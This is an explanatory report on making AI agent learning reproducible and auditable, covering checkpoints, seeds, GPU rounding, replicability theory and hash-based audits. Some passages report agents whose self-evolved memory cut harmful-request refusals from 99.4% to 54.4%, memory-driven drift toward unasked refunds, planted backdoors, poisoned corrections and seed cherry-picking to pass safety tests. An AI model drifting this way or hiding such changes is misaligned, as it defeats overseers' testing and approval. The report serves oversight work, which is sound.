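# Deterministic learning in AI agents: reproducible and auditable updates

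## How an agent learns, and what has to be recorded to repeat it

Learning in an AI system is deterministic when the same starting system, recorded experience and update procedure always produce exactly the same resulting system. Someone else can then repeat the learning from the records and compare the two results. This matters for overseeing AI agents because an agent that learns after its tests may differ from the version that passed them.

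An AI agent is a model, today usually a large language model, with access to tools such as a file system, a web browser or a payment service. The model picks an action, software carries it out and returns the result, and the model picks again until the task ends. An agent can do this without learning. For example, it can use a failed test to repair one program and then approach the next program exactly as before. In *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, a survey of agents that write software, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) count an agent as changed only when something it keeps from the experience shapes its later work.

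Learning can change several parts of an agent. The weights are the numbers inside the model, often billions of them, that determine its output for a given input. Memory is a store of notes that software gives the model when they seem relevant. Skills are reusable procedures, often short scripts or instructions, and prompts are the standing text that accompanies every task. Experience can also change the program around the model, which sets the order of steps and the checks between them. Of the 108 methods that Zhou and colleagues catalogue, only 14 mainly change the weights, while 51 mainly change memory, skills, tools or context, and 43 mainly change the surrounding program. However, most exact results on repeatable learning concern weights, which few of these methods mainly change.

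Changes outside the weights can also have large effects. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent work through a set of software repairs for three rounds and distil its own strategies into memory. Before this, the agent refused 99.4% of harmful coding requests on a safety test. With the strategies in its context and its weights unchanged, it refused 54.4%. This is one agent on one test, but it is enough to show that an agent can behave very differently without any change to its weights.

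Agent state therefore means everything that determines how an agent acts and learns next: weights, optimizer state, memory, skills, prompts, code version and random-number state.

### One training step

Training changes a model's weights in small steps. In each step, the model makes a prediction for an example, and a loss function turns the gap between the prediction and the desired answer into a single number. Software then computes the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise or fall as that weight changes. The optimizer moves every weight in the direction that lowers the loss, and a setting called the learning rate scales the move.

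A model with one weight shows how the order of training examples can change what is learned. The prediction is w·x, the loss is (w·x − y)², the learning rate is 0.1, and w starts at 0. Example A has x = 1 and a desired answer y = 1. The prediction is 0 and the gradient is −2, so w moves to 0.2. Example B has x = 2 and y = 0. The prediction is now 0.4 and the gradient is 1.6, so w drops to 0.04. If B comes first instead, the prediction of 0 is already right and w doesn't change, and then A moves it to 0.2. The final weight is five times as large as before, even though the data and the procedure are the same.

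Most optimizers also keep state between training steps. Adam, a common choice for language models, keeps running averages of each weight's past gradients and of their squares. Two models with the same weights but different averages give the same answers until the next training step, when their weights diverge. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) therefore requires a repeated training run to match the optimizer state as well as the model.

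A checkpoint is a saved copy of the agent's state at one point in its learning. In ordinary machine learning, a checkpoint contains less. In *Saving and Loading Models*, Inkawhich (2018) tells programmers who want to resume training to save the optimizer state along with the weights, which often makes the file two to three times as large as the model alone. Inkawhich does not mention memory, skills or prompts, because the software that trains a model has none, so an agent's operator has to add them to the checkpoint.

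Randomness enters at many points. Training software shuffles the examples and may switch off random parts of the network at each step. A language model usually picks each word at random from a weighted list of candidates. Computers make these random choices with a pseudorandom generator, a procedure that produces a long, random-looking sequence from one starting number, the seed. The same generator with the same seed produces the same sequence, so the record has to include both. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) point out in *OPEN-1B* that an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA graphics chip and an Apple graphics chip produce three different sequences from one seed. Anyone who resumes halfway through also needs the generator's position at that point.

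The last tool is the cryptographic hash. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters. Changing one bit of the file gives an entirely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same string. Abdullah X's largest starting checkpoint takes up about 11 gigabytes, but two people who each have a copy can check whether their copies are identical by comparing 64 characters. The comparison shows whether two agents differ but not by how much, so it can't distinguish a change in the last digit of one weight from two entirely unrelated agents.

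### The update as a function

All of this fits into one line:

next state = U(present state, experience, random draws)

The update rule U turns the current agent state and new experience into the next agent state. The agent that went into service is s₀, the agent after one update is s₁, and so on. Shao and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues use nearly the same formula, but without the random draws. Zhou and colleagues also add a step, which this report calls an update gate, in which the operator or the system accepts or rejects the proposed change.

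The random draws should be listed as a separate input. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026), which argues for agents that keep learning after release, defines a learning rule as a map from an agent's history to a probability distribution over policies, where a policy is a way of choosing actions. Under that definition, one history can lead to many different agents. If the draws are also treated as an input, the history and the draws together determine a single policy. Strictly, the random-number state in s₀ already determines the draws from a seeded generator. But an agent may also call a model that another company runs, with a seed the operator never sees, and then the operator can only record the model's output.

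If each update gives the same output for the same inputs, a chain of updates does too. Starting from the same s₀, with the same experience and the same random draws in the same order, the first update produces the same s₁, the second produces the same s₂, and so on. Abdullah X rightly calls this argument "intentionally elementary". The hard part is getting a real system to satisfy its premise. His largest test continued the training of Pythia 2.8B, an open language model, on a single graphics chip. Repeating the run reproduced all 2,775,208,960 numbers in the model, as well as the optimizer state. The model read a fixed dataset, called no tools and was corrected by nobody, so its experience was about as easy to record as possible.

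For an agent, repeating U takes the following:

- The starting checkpoint, complete, with memory, skills, prompts and the generator's position as well as weights and optimizer state.
- The experience log, which is the ordered record of inputs, actions, tool results, feedback and random draws from which the agent learned. For weight updates it also has to show how the software grouped examples into batches.
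- The update rule as it actually ran, meaning the code, the learning rate and other settings, the versions of the libraries underneath, and the type of machine.

Someone who wants to check the result also needs hashes of the original states, and intermediate checkpoints make the check much easier. Donaghy and colleagues published a checkpoint for every 100 steps of their model's training, so that a checker who doubts one step can start from a nearby checkpoint instead of from the beginning.

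### A refund rule, learned and relearned

Suppose an agent handles refunds for a small furniture shop. On Monday it turns down a customer who wants to return a $40 lamp but has lost the receipt. The manager overrules it and tells it to refund anything under $50 without a receipt if the order is on file. On Wednesday she adds that gift cards always need a receipt. After each correction, the model writes a note to memory, and when two notes conflict, the newer one takes precedence. On Thursday night a training run updates the model's weights using the week's corrected cases. On Friday the shop's auditor wants to rebuild the current agent from Monday's checkpoint.

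Suppose the log holds the customers' messages and the agent's replies but not the manager's corrections, because she made them in a separate chat program that wasn't connected to the log. The rebuilt agent never learns the rule and still refuses to refund the lamp. A partial record could be worse. If the log holds only a thumbs-down, the model has to infer what was wrong, and it could reasonably infer the wrong rule, such as "be more generous with refunds."

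Suppose every correction was recorded, but not the order in which they were made. If the auditor applies Wednesday's correction first, the general rule becomes the newer note and overrides it. The rebuilt agent then refunds a $30 gift card without a receipt, which the original agent would have refused to do. Order also matters in Thursday's training run, for the reason illustrated by the one-weight model.

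Without the recorded seed, the model may word its notes differently in a repeat run, because it samples the wording at random. One run might produce "refund orders under $50 without a receipt if the order is on file" and another "small orders do not need a receipt". Either would pass as a summary of what the manager said, but they can lead to different decisions on a $60 order. The runs then keep diverging, because the model writes later notes with the earlier ones in its context.

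Of these, losing the code version causes the most trouble. The auditor could have every input right and still get a different hash if the vendor has since upgraded the training library, or updated the memory software so that it merges similar notes where it used to keep both. PyTorch is one of the standard libraries for this work, and its *Reproducibility* (2018), a manual page that its developers still maintain, says that users cannot count on identical results across releases or even across individual changes to the code. Without a record of the code version, the auditor cannot tell from the two hashes whether the vendor changed the software or somebody slipped in an extra correction.

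The shop is invented, but research on agent memory describes similar cases. Shao and colleagues describe a service agent whose memory links refunds with good ratings and which then offers refunds to customers who never asked. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a set of tests for harm that builds up through agents' memories, includes an agent that comes to recommend approving refunds below 15 to 20 yuan without investigation. In both cases each stored experience looks harmless on its own, so an overseer needs the whole log to find out where the rule came from.

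### When the state changes

How hard the recording is depends a good deal on when the agent learns.

A frozen agent is one whose weights and persistent memory do not change in use. Behdin and colleagues call this practice "train-then-fix". Their examples include AlphaGo, which beat Lee Sedol at Go with a policy that stayed the same throughout the match. A product that has a fixed model but saves notes about its users is not frozen in this sense, because the notes can change its behavior, as shown by the fall in refusals that Shao and colleagues measured.

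Other agents learn in scheduled batches. The operator gathers experience, runs the update at a set time, and serves one fixed state until the next update. The interval can be as short as one and a half to two hours, which is how long Cursor Tab, a tool that predicts a programmer's next edit, takes to deploy a model, collect data, and update it. Behdin and colleagues present this as a case of continual learning because the learning never ends. For record-keeping, it looks more like a very fast batch schedule. If the cycle ran around the clock, it would produce twelve to sixteen distinct agents a day, each fixed for long enough to be saved and hashed.

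In the stricter sense used here, an agent that learns continually changes while it works, perhaps after every exchange. The furniture shop's agent updates its memory this way but updates its weights on a schedule, and such mixtures are easy to build. Zhou and colleagues describe a trade-off in when to adopt a change. Adopting it early makes use of fresh feedback but relies on little evidence, while waiting leaves time to validate the change but delays the benefit. An agent that changes after every exchange is also harder to oversee, because there is no natural pause in which to test it.

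Approval is based on tests. Somebody examined s₀, found its behaviour acceptable and deployed it, but by Friday the customers are dealing with s₃. Behdin and colleagues consider the objection that a fixed policy is safer because developers can test it thoroughly before release. They reply that the world changes anyway, so a fixed policy either degrades or needs people to step in, and both carry risks. This seems right about frozen agents, since a refund agent that is never updated for a new consumer law gets worse at its job. But it doesn't extend the approval of s₀ to s₃.

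The obvious remedy is to save s₃ and test it, which is worth doing for scheduled updates and requires only a checkpoint, not deterministic learning. But a saved copy does not show how the agent reached that state. Tests only sample an agent's behaviour, so they can miss a backdoor, a hidden response to a trigger that the tester does not know to try. Donaghy and colleagues raise this worry about language models, where a few training examples can be enough to plant one. If the auditor can start from the approved s₀, apply the declared log and arrive at the same hash as the agent in service, then the declared experience is enough to account for that agent, and an undeclared example that altered it would have caused a mismatch. The auditor still has to find out by other means whether the manager's refund rule was a good one to learn.

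## Deterministic, reproducible, replicable and predictable learning

"Deterministic", "reproducible", "replicable" and "predictable" name different properties, though people often use them interchangeably, and a learner can have some without the others. The furniture shop's auditor compares two hashes, which is a fair test only if repeating the learning faithfully gives exactly the same bits. Whether it does depends on what differs between the two runs, such as the computer or the number of chips. A researcher might ask whether another week of similar customers would have produced the same agent. The manager mostly wants to know what the agent will do tomorrow.

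"Deterministic learning" is also the name of an unrelated method in control engineering, which Cong Wang and David Hill developed in the 2000s for machines such as robot arms. A small neural network inside the controller learns how the machine behaves as it follows a repeating path. Because the path keeps returning to the same region, the weights that affect the network's output there converge. Wang and Hill proved this without treating the data as a random sample, so "deterministic" in their work means "not statistical" rather than that a run can be repeated from a log with identical bits.

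### From one machine to another

Learning is deterministic if the same computation gives the same result each time on the same machine and software. It is bitwise reproducible if it also gives identical bits on different machines. Donaghy and colleagues insist on this distinction, and call a result reproducible only if an ordinary processor and a graphics chip, or two different models of graphics chip, produce the same value down to the last digit. The "deterministic mode" of most training software doesn't guarantee bitwise reproducibility. A run can repeat perfectly on one chip and still differ from the same run on another, mainly because computers round after every addition and different chips add numbers in different orders.

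Changing the software can change the results, just as changing the chip can. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a graphics chip. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* that two implementations of one kernel can both be deterministic and still produce results that are not bitwise identical.

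Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CertiSum*, divide the problem more finely. They want three kinds of invariance for the values that a model computes, which in training include the gradients, the weights and the optimizer state:

- Run-to-run invariance means that the values stay the same when the same configuration runs again.
- Parallelization invariance means that they stay the same however the software divides the work among processors.
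- Hardware invariance means that they stay the same on chips from different vendors.

Run-to-run invariance is the same as determinism, and a system can easily have it without the other two. Rhyner and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B-Base, an open language model, on two graphics chips and then on four, with everything else unchanged. Repeating the two-chip run gave bit-for-bit identical results. On four chips, some of the model's next-word predictions were different before any training, and the training loss differed too. Eighteen times as many predictions changed when the software stored numbers in a 4-bit format as when it used a common 16-bit format.

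An auditor will rarely own as many chips as the developer, so for large runs, how the work is divided among chips matters as much as the type of chip. Reproducing such a run bit for bit therefore requires all three invariances. A claim of reproducibility should also specify which machines it covers and for how long. Rhyner and colleagues tested their method, which avoids rounding inside long sums, for 200 training steps on one model of AMD chip and one of NVIDIA chip.

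A learner can use random draws and still be deterministic, provided that the log contains the seed. It only stops being deterministic when something outside the record affects the result, such as which of several parallel calculations finishes first. However, a recorded seed doesn't show why the operator chose it. An operator could train with a hundred seeds, keep the agent that does best on a safety test and publish only that seed. The run would repeat exactly, but the good test result might still be luck.

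### One changed bit

Determinism guarantees the same result from the same starting point. It guarantees nothing about a starting point that is almost the same.

In very simple models this hardly matters. If two copies of the one-weight model from the previous section start with slightly different weights and both train repeatedly on example A, each step multiplies the difference between their weights by 0.8. After 100 steps, the difference has shrunk by a factor of about five billion. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (Summers and Dinneen, 2021) reports the same pattern in single-layer models, where two copies that start one bit apart stay close throughout training.

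Networks with more layers behaved very differently. Summers and Dinneen trained a 14-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, and made the training fully deterministic. They then trained a second copy the same way, but changed one weight in the first layer by the smallest amount the number format allows, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. The two accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points after one pass through the training data, 2.33 points after two passes, and 10.42 points after three (41.27% against 30.85%). By the end of training they were close again, at 90.0% for the first copy and 90.12% for the second.

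Models with similar final scores can still behave differently, though. When Summers and Dinneen trained 100 copies from different random starting weights, the accuracies had a standard deviation of only 0.23 percentage points, but two copies gave different labels to 10.7% of the test images on average. Changing a single bit of the starting weights caused roughly as much variation in performance as changing all of them. So did the order of calculations in NVIDIA's library of neural-network operations, a source of noise that most programmers ignore. The library sometimes changes the order to save time, and in one test this altered the output of an operation by 0.003%. Copies that differed only in this respect disagreed on 10.5% of the images.

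An almost deterministic run may be little better for an auditor than an ordinary one. In this classifier, an error in the tenth decimal place could change how the model labels one image in ten, and comparing accuracies would not reveal the difference.

But these networks started from random weights, whereas an agent that learns in use starts from a model that has already been trained at length. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, tested how sensitivity changes during training. They trained a network up to a chosen step, made two copies and slightly changed the weights of one. Then they trained both to the end with the same seeds, the same order of examples and deterministic computation. When they left the weights unchanged, the two copies ended up identical, so any difference had to come from the change.

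To compare the finished networks, they blended the two sets of weights in varying proportions and measured the loss of each blend. If the loss stays low for every blend, the two networks count as variants of one solution. If it rises in between, there is a barrier, and training has found two different solutions.

In a 20-layer classifier trained for 25,000 steps, changing a single weight at the start created a barrier, even though the change was much smaller than the noise from nondeterministic hardware. The same changes had much less effect after about 125 steps, or 0.5% of training. Halfway through training, a change had to be about a tenth the size of the initial weights to create a barrier.

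This seems to conflict with the older study by Summers and Dinneen, which kept the first 50 of 500 passes identical before letting the runs vary and found that the final models still varied nearly as much. Both results can be right, because the experiments differ in two ways. First, Summers and Dinneen let the random draws differ at every later step, while Kwok and colleagues made one change and kept everything else the same. A network well into its training may tolerate one small change but not repeated ones. Second, Summers and Dinneen measured the spread in accuracy rather than barriers.

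The absence of a barrier is also a much weaker condition than bitwise identity. Kwok and colleagues trained a network on one set of photographs, then trained it further on another. Early in this second phase, they changed its weights by 0.001%, 0.1% or 1% of their initial scale. No measurable barrier appeared between the networks trained with and without the change, but the straight-line distance between their final weights was 39.4, 39.5 and 40.4 respectively. Making the change a thousand times larger barely affected the final distance. An auditor's hashes would not match in any of the three cases, although the networks are closely related.

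The results were less reassuring for language models, which most agents run on. Kwok and colleagues took versions of BERT, an older language model, saved at different points in its original training, and trained each one further on five language tasks. On two of the tasks, the version with the most original training had the largest barriers. They saw a similar pattern when they trained OLMo-1B, a small open language model, on school mathematics problems. Each result averages only two runs, but the results are evidence against the assumption that a heavily trained model will be insensitive to small errors.

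In both studies, the two copies trained on the same examples, but an agent's actions partly determine what it learns from next, which can magnify small differences. If one changed bit leads the refund agent to word a reply differently, the customer may answer differently, and the two copies then learn from different conversations. Neither study measured this effect, but it probably makes agents more sensitive to small changes. Repeating the update from a fixed log removes this particular effect, because every run uses the same recorded conversations.

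### A fresh sample

Exact repetition requires the original data, whereas a learner is replicable if it reaches the same result, with high probability, from a fresh sample of the same kind of data. Impagliazzo, Lei and colleagues (2022) introduced the formal definition in *Reproducibility in Learning*. They first called the property "reproducibility" but later switched to "replicability" to match the Association for Computing Machinery's usage.

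Let D be a probability distribution over examples, let S₁ and S₂ be two independent samples from D, and let r be a string of random bits. A(S; r) is what the learner A produces from the sample S with the random bits r. The learner is ρ-replicable if, for every distribution D,

Pr[A(S₁; r) ≠ A(S₂; r)] ≤ ρ

The probability is over the draw of both samples and of r. The two outputs must be identical, not just similar. Both runs use the same random bits r. Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Computational Landscape of Replicable Learning* that this is easy in practice, because the two parties only need to share a seed.

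Replicability by definition doesn't require accuracy. A learner that ignores its data and always gives the same answer is perfectly replicable, so any useful result must also require accuracy.

To illustrate the definition, suppose two people each flip the same coin 10,000 times to estimate how often it lands heads. If the coin is close to fair, their estimates differ by about 0.0056 on average. Reporting the raw proportion of heads is deterministic, since the same flips always give the same proportion, but it is far from replicable, because the two proportions match exactly only about 0.6% of the time.

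Rounding solves this problem for most coins, but not all. The two people could divide the range from 0 to 1 into cells of width 0.1 and each report the midpoint of the cell that contains their estimate. But 0.5 is a boundary between cells, so if the coin is exactly fair, each estimate is about equally likely to land on either side, and the two reports differ about half the time. More flips don't help, because the estimates get closer to 0.5 but still fall on both sides of it.

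Impagliazzo and colleagues solve this by shifting the whole grid by a random amount and using the same shift in both runs. Suppose the two estimates are 0.5031 and 0.4975. With a boundary at 0.5, the runs would output 0.55 and 0.45. If the shared shift puts the boundaries at 0.437 and 0.537 instead, both estimates fall into the same cell, and both runs output 0.487. They disagree only if a boundary lands in the gap of 0.0056 between the estimates. Since boundaries are 0.1 apart, the probability of this is 0.0056 / 0.1, or about 5.6%. Because the shift is random, no coin is especially likely to cause a disagreement.

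The rounding reduces accuracy, since it can move a report by up to 0.05. Replicability also takes a lot of data. Reducing the rate of disagreement from 5.6% to 1% on the same grid requires an average gap of 0.001, which takes about 318,000 flips, 32 times as many as before.

Impagliazzo and colleagues prove that replicability requires extra data even without rounding. Suppose a coin's probability of heads is at least τ above or below one half, and the learner has to say which. For a fixed chance of error, an ordinary learner needs on the order of 1/τ² flips. A ρ-replicable learner needs on the order of 1/(τ²ρ²), and no method can do much better. Halving ρ, the permitted rate of disagreement, therefore requires about four times as much data.

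Replicability and determinism are separate properties, but a replicable learner might usually give the same result on a different machine, because a rounding error in the tenth digit is far less likely than a new set of coin flips to push an estimate over a boundary. The results would still agree only with high probability, and an auditor who compares hashes wants certainty.

### Why the two runs have to share their random bits

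It may seem that a clever enough rule could do without the shared shift. A short argument rules this out.

Any accurate rule for deciding whether a coin favours heads or tails almost always answers "tails" when the coin clearly favours tails and "heads" when it clearly favours heads. As the coin's bias shifts from tails to heads, the chance of the answer "heads" rises smoothly, because a slightly different coin makes each sequence of flips only slightly more or less likely. For some coin in the middle, the chance is therefore exactly one half, and two independent runs on that coin disagree half the time. Accuracy doesn't matter for that coin, since neither answer is clearly right, but the definition requires replicability for every distribution.

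Using separate random bits in each run doesn't help, because the two runs are then independent draws from the same even split. If the runs share their random bits r, each value of r gives a rule with its own problematic coin. Only a small share of the values of r are problematic for any given coin, and because both runs use the same r, they avoid those values together.

The two parties also have to fix the shift r before they see the data. Otherwise, someone could choose a shift that puts both estimates in the same cell, which would make the agreement meaningless.

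### What replicability costs

Learning a rule for classifying cases is harder than estimating one number. Theorists often measure this difficulty by the VC dimension d, the largest number of cases that the candidate rules can label in every possible combination. Rules of the form "refund if the price is below t" have d = 1. We can choose t so that any single item is refunded or refused, but no t refuses the cheaper of two items and refunds the more expensive one.

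In the agnostic setting, where none of the candidate rules may be exactly right, an ordinary learner needs on the order of d/α² examples to get within α of the best error rate that any of them achieves. In the realizable setting, where one of the rules is exactly right, on the order of d/α examples are enough.

Strict replicability is impossible even for the price rule if the price can be any real number. *Approximate Replicability in Learning* (Hopkins, Impagliazzo and Ye, 2026) cites an earlier proof that no replicable learner exists for such thresholds. The proof uses a link with differential privacy, a formal limit on how much a result may reveal about any one example. Roughly, the problem is that a grid's width must be chosen in advance. A width of 0.1 makes sense for the coin because error is measured on the same scale. For the threshold, error depends on how many customers end up on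 the wrong side, and all the prices might lie within a millionth of a cent of each other, so no fixed width is fine enough for every case.

Hopkins and colleagues therefore study three weaker requirements and work out how many examples each one takes in the agnostic setting:

| Requirement | What has to match between runs | Labelled examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | Nothing | d/α² |
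| Pointwise replicability | The label of any one case fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − ρ | d/(ρ²α²) + 1/(ρ²α⁴) |
| Approximate replicability | The labels of all but a share ρ of cases, with probability at least 1 − ρ | d/(ρ²α²), plus terms that do not grow with d |
| Semi-replicability | The whole rule, with probability at least 1 − ρ, when both runs also share about d/α unlabelled cases | d²/(ρ²α²) |

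These figures leave out constant and logarithmic factors. They assume that every example is drawn independently from one fixed distribution, and the pointwise result also assumes that the possible cases can be listed one by one. Hopkins and colleagues show that no learner can do much better when d is large.

In the shop, pointwise replicability would mean that any particular customer could expect the same decision from two agents that had learned from different weeks of data, though the agents might differ on some other customer. With ρ at 5%, the main term in the number of examples needed is 400 times as large as in ordinary learning. But if one candidate rule is exactly right, approximate replicability at a fixed ρ takes the same number of examples as ordinary learning, up to constant and logarithmic factors.

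All three weaker requirements still need shared random bits. Hopkins and colleagues prove that no accurate deterministic learner can guarantee, with 99% probability, that the two rules agree on even half of all cases, for any class of rules with d of at least 2.

Strict replicability is possible when the number of candidate rules is finite, but it can require many more examples than ordinary learning. Larsen, Mathiasen and colleagues (2026) study this in *The Sample Complexity of Replicable Realizable PAC Learning* (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"), assuming that one of the candidate rules is exactly right. With |H| candidate rules and a permitted error of ε, an ordinary learner then needs on the order of log|H|/ε examples. They construct a class of rules for which every replicable learner needs at least about (log|H|)^(3/2)/ε examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. If log|H|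 grows a hundredfold, the ordinary learner needs a hundred times as many examples, while the lower bound for replicable learners grows about a thousandfold.

This bound is for the worst case, and many classes of rules could be easier. The proof also requires extreme values, with a VC dimension of at least 10¹¹ and error, failure and disagreement rates of at most one in 10,000. For the hard cases in their proof, Larsen and colleagues also give a learner that comes close to the bound, so the exponent of 3/2 is correct for those cases. It is an open question whether some other class needs an exponent of 2, as is already known for the agnostic setting, and they say they are divided on it.

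These numbers don't apply to an agent like the one in the shop, because its experience is not a set of independent draws from one distribution. Its customers react to its decisions, and customers in December may want different things from customers in June. Kalavasis and colleagues mention replicable algorithms for reinforcement learning, in which a learner improves by acting and receiving rewards. That is closer to an agent's situation, but proofs for such algorithms don't carry over to a language model that learns from conversations.

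### Predicting what the agent will do

An agent is predictable if an observer can say what it will do without running it. Neither determinism nor bitwise reproducibility makes an agent predictable. A file has the same SHA-256 hash on every machine, but nobody knows how to find that hash without calculating it. A network that changes completely after a one-bit change is similarly hard to predict. Anyone with the checkpoint, the log and a suitable machine can find out which agent an update produces, but probably only by running the update.

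An agent can also be predictable without being deterministic. Suppose the shop's payment software rejects every refund above $200. Even if the agent chooses its words at random and keeps no log, the manager can confidently predict that it won't pay out a $500 refund tomorrow. This prediction covers only one aspect of the agent's behaviour, but it might be the one she cares about most.

A frozen agent is the simplest deterministic learner, because its update rule returns the state it received. Its behaviour can still change. For example, the refund agent might check a delivery company's website and offer a refund when a parcel is not marked "delivered". If the company replaces "delivered" with "completed", the agent will start refunding parcels that arrived safely. Its hash will be unchanged, and replaying the previous day's log would reproduce that day's decisions. To predict the mistaken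 refunds, the manager would have needed to know about the website as well as the agent.

A run can also be exactly repeatable even if the agent learned from poisoned data, meaning examples that somebody planted to change the result. Suppose a fraudster poses as the manager and adds a correction saying that regular customers never need a receipt. The log contains the correction, so an auditor who repeats the run gets the same agent, with the same false rule and the same hash, on every machine that supports bitwise reproduction.

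Replicability could help more in detecting a planted correction. Larsen and colleagues point out that other people could use their own data to check whether the original training data was cherry-picked, and the same reasoning applies here. If the shop had a replicable learner, it could run it again on fresh, honest corrections. If the planted correction had changed the result, the two runs would probably disagree, which runs on honest data seldom do. But if fraudsters regularly send a share of the corrections, the fresh sample will contain false ones too, and the second run will probably learn the same false rule.

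## Making weight updates repeat bit for bit

A repeated training run may not match the original bit for bit, even with the same code, data and seed. The main reason is rounding, because its effect depends on details that training code usually doesn't specify.

In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. The format stores 24 significant binary digits, so near 100 million it can only represent multiples of 8. The first calculation therefore rounds 100,000,001 to 100,000,000 before subtracting. The second cancels the large numbers before adding the 1, so no rounding is needed.

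Training involves many long sums. OPEN-1B, the model that Donaghy and colleagues trained so that outsiders could repeat any step, has 1.61 billion weights. In its linear layers, each output is a sum of 2,048 or 5,632 products. In most training steps, the gradient for each weight in these layers is a sum of contributions from about 4.7 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Each rounding error is tiny, but Summers and Dinneen showed with their classifier that two runs can drift far apart after a change in the last digit of one weight.

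### Why identical code gives different weights

A graphics chip saves time by splitting a long sum among many threads and then combining their results. Suppose the numbers are 100,000,000 followed by eight 1s. A single thread that adds from left to right loses every 1 to rounding and ends with 100,000,000. If a second thread adds the 1s separately, the chip combines 100,000,000 with 8 and gets the correct total, 100,000,008. Yang and colleagues show that the number of threads and the number of values each one holds both affect the order of the additions. A programmer who changes either number to make the code faster can therefore change the result.

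This kind of sum still repeats on the same chip if the split stays the same, but atomic additions may not. They are common in the training of attention, the part of a language model that lets each token draw on other tokens. Several processors on the chip each compute part of the gradient for one token, and the fastest method lets each add its part to a shared total as soon as it finishes. The hardware ensures that no addition is lost, but the order of the additions depends on which processor finishes first, which can vary between runs on the same chip.

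*DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect by repeating one backward pass, the stage of training that computes gradients, ten times on identical inputs. The largest deviation in the gradient averaged 0.00024 when every token could draw on every other, and 0.00049 when tokens could draw only on earlier ones, as in most language models. With a fixed order of addition, the deviation was exactly 0 in both cases. These are absolute differences in a single operation, so they don't measure how much a finished model would change.

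The software may also use a different kernel from one run to the next. An autotuner compiles many versions of a kernel, times them and keeps the fastest. Versions that divide up the work differently may round differently. NVIDIA's matrix library, cuBLAS, selects a method based on the matrices' dimensions, using rules that NVIDIA doesn't fully publish. Yang and colleagues reconstructed cuBLAS's arithmetic well enough to write kernels that matched it bit for bit on three NVIDIA chips, apart from cases affected by a bug they found in cuBLAS. They also built a checker that sorts compiled kernels into groups with identical results, so that an autotuner can search for the fastest kernel within one group.

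Some settings, such as how far ahead a kernel loads its data, affect speed but not the order of additions, so they don't change the result. But a graphics driver sometimes generates the final machine code when a program loads, so a driver update can change the bits of the result even if the program hasn't changed. A full record of the update rule should therefore include the driver version.

Even a single operation can round differently on different chips. Many chips can compute a × b + c in one fused step that rounds once, or in two steps that round twice. With three significant decimal digits, 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60 gives 0.0088 in one step. In two steps, the product 5.6088 rounds to 5.61, and the answer is 0.01. Compilers can use either method, and which one they use varies by chip. Chips also handle numbers closer to zero than about 10⁻³⁸ differently. Apple's graphics chips replace them with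 zero, while NVIDIA's chips and ordinary processors keep them by default.

Three more causes have nothing to do with rounding a single operation:

- Random numbers. Different makes of chip come with different generators. Even on one NVIDIA chip, which thread draws which number depends on how the software splits the calculation.
- Data order. Most data loaders deal out training examples in a different order when the number of chips changes.
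- Communication. Chips that train a model together have to add up their gradients. NVIDIA's communication library chooses the order of these additions according to the number of chips and the connections between them. Donaghy and colleagues found that adding the same gradients on a single chip came within about one part in 100 billion of the library's result, but the bits still differed.

### Fixing the order of every operation

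The more obvious remedy is to specify everything that training code normally leaves open. Gensyn, the company behind OPEN-1B, did this with RepOps, a proprietary library that replaces the standard mathematical operations.

RepOps adds numbers in the same order on every chip, even where another order would be faster. It always computes a × b + c in two steps. It also replaces very small numbers with zero on all chips, because Apple's chips do so anyway. Donaghy and colleagues describe a general rule that, for all machines to get the same result, each has to adopt the behaviour of the least capable one.

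The rule also covers simple operations such as division. An ordinary processor divides by 6 directly, while NVIDIA's software multiplies by a rounded value of 1/6, so the last digit of the answer can differ. OPEN-1B's software therefore computes every average by multiplying by a precomputed reciprocal.

RepOps calculates each random number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence, so any chip can calculate the 5,000th number on its own and get the same value. An ordinary generator has to produce the first 4,999 numbers before it gets to the 5,000th, so the result depends on which chips drew the earlier ones. OPEN-1B doesn't switch off random parts of the network during training, so it needs random numbers mainly for the starting weights and the order of the data.

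The data stream works on a similar principle. One generator chooses which source, such as web pages or computer code, supplies the next document. Two others shuffle the files within each source and the documents within each file. The software joins the documents end to end, cuts the result into numbered windows of 4,097 tokens, and then assigns the windows to chips. With R chips, window m goes to the chip whose number is the remainder when m is divided by R. Window 60 goes to chip 12 in a cluster of 48 and to chip 4 in a cluster of eight, but it always contains the same text. The programmers had to avoid Python's built-in hash function when they seeded the shuffles, because it can return a different value for the same name each time a program starts.

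The remaining task is to make the gradient sums repeatable. OPEN-1B trained on six machines with eight chips each. Within a machine, each chip adds up one part of the gradient. The chips first send each other the pieces they need, which involves no arithmetic and so no rounding. Each chip then adds the eight contributions in order of chip number. Between machines, the software adds gradients in pairs, then adds the resulting sums in pairs, and so on. Someone can repeat a step on one computer by processing the shares of the 48 chips one after another and grouping the additions in the same way.

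The guarantee depends on that grouping. A new run on 24 chips would read the same data in the same order but group the gradient sums differently, unless its software imitated the original 48 chips. Rhyner and colleagues also point out that the OPEN-1B team report no replay on a different number of chips. The team did get some evidence from their own cluster. Engineering problems split the run into seven segments, and after each restart the team could compare the hashes of repeated steps with the original hashes.

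### Making the sums exact

In low-precision matrix multiplication, the same additions in the same order can still give different bits, because chips from different vendors round intermediate results differently. If the sum is exact, meaning no addition needs rounding, every order gives the same total on every chip.

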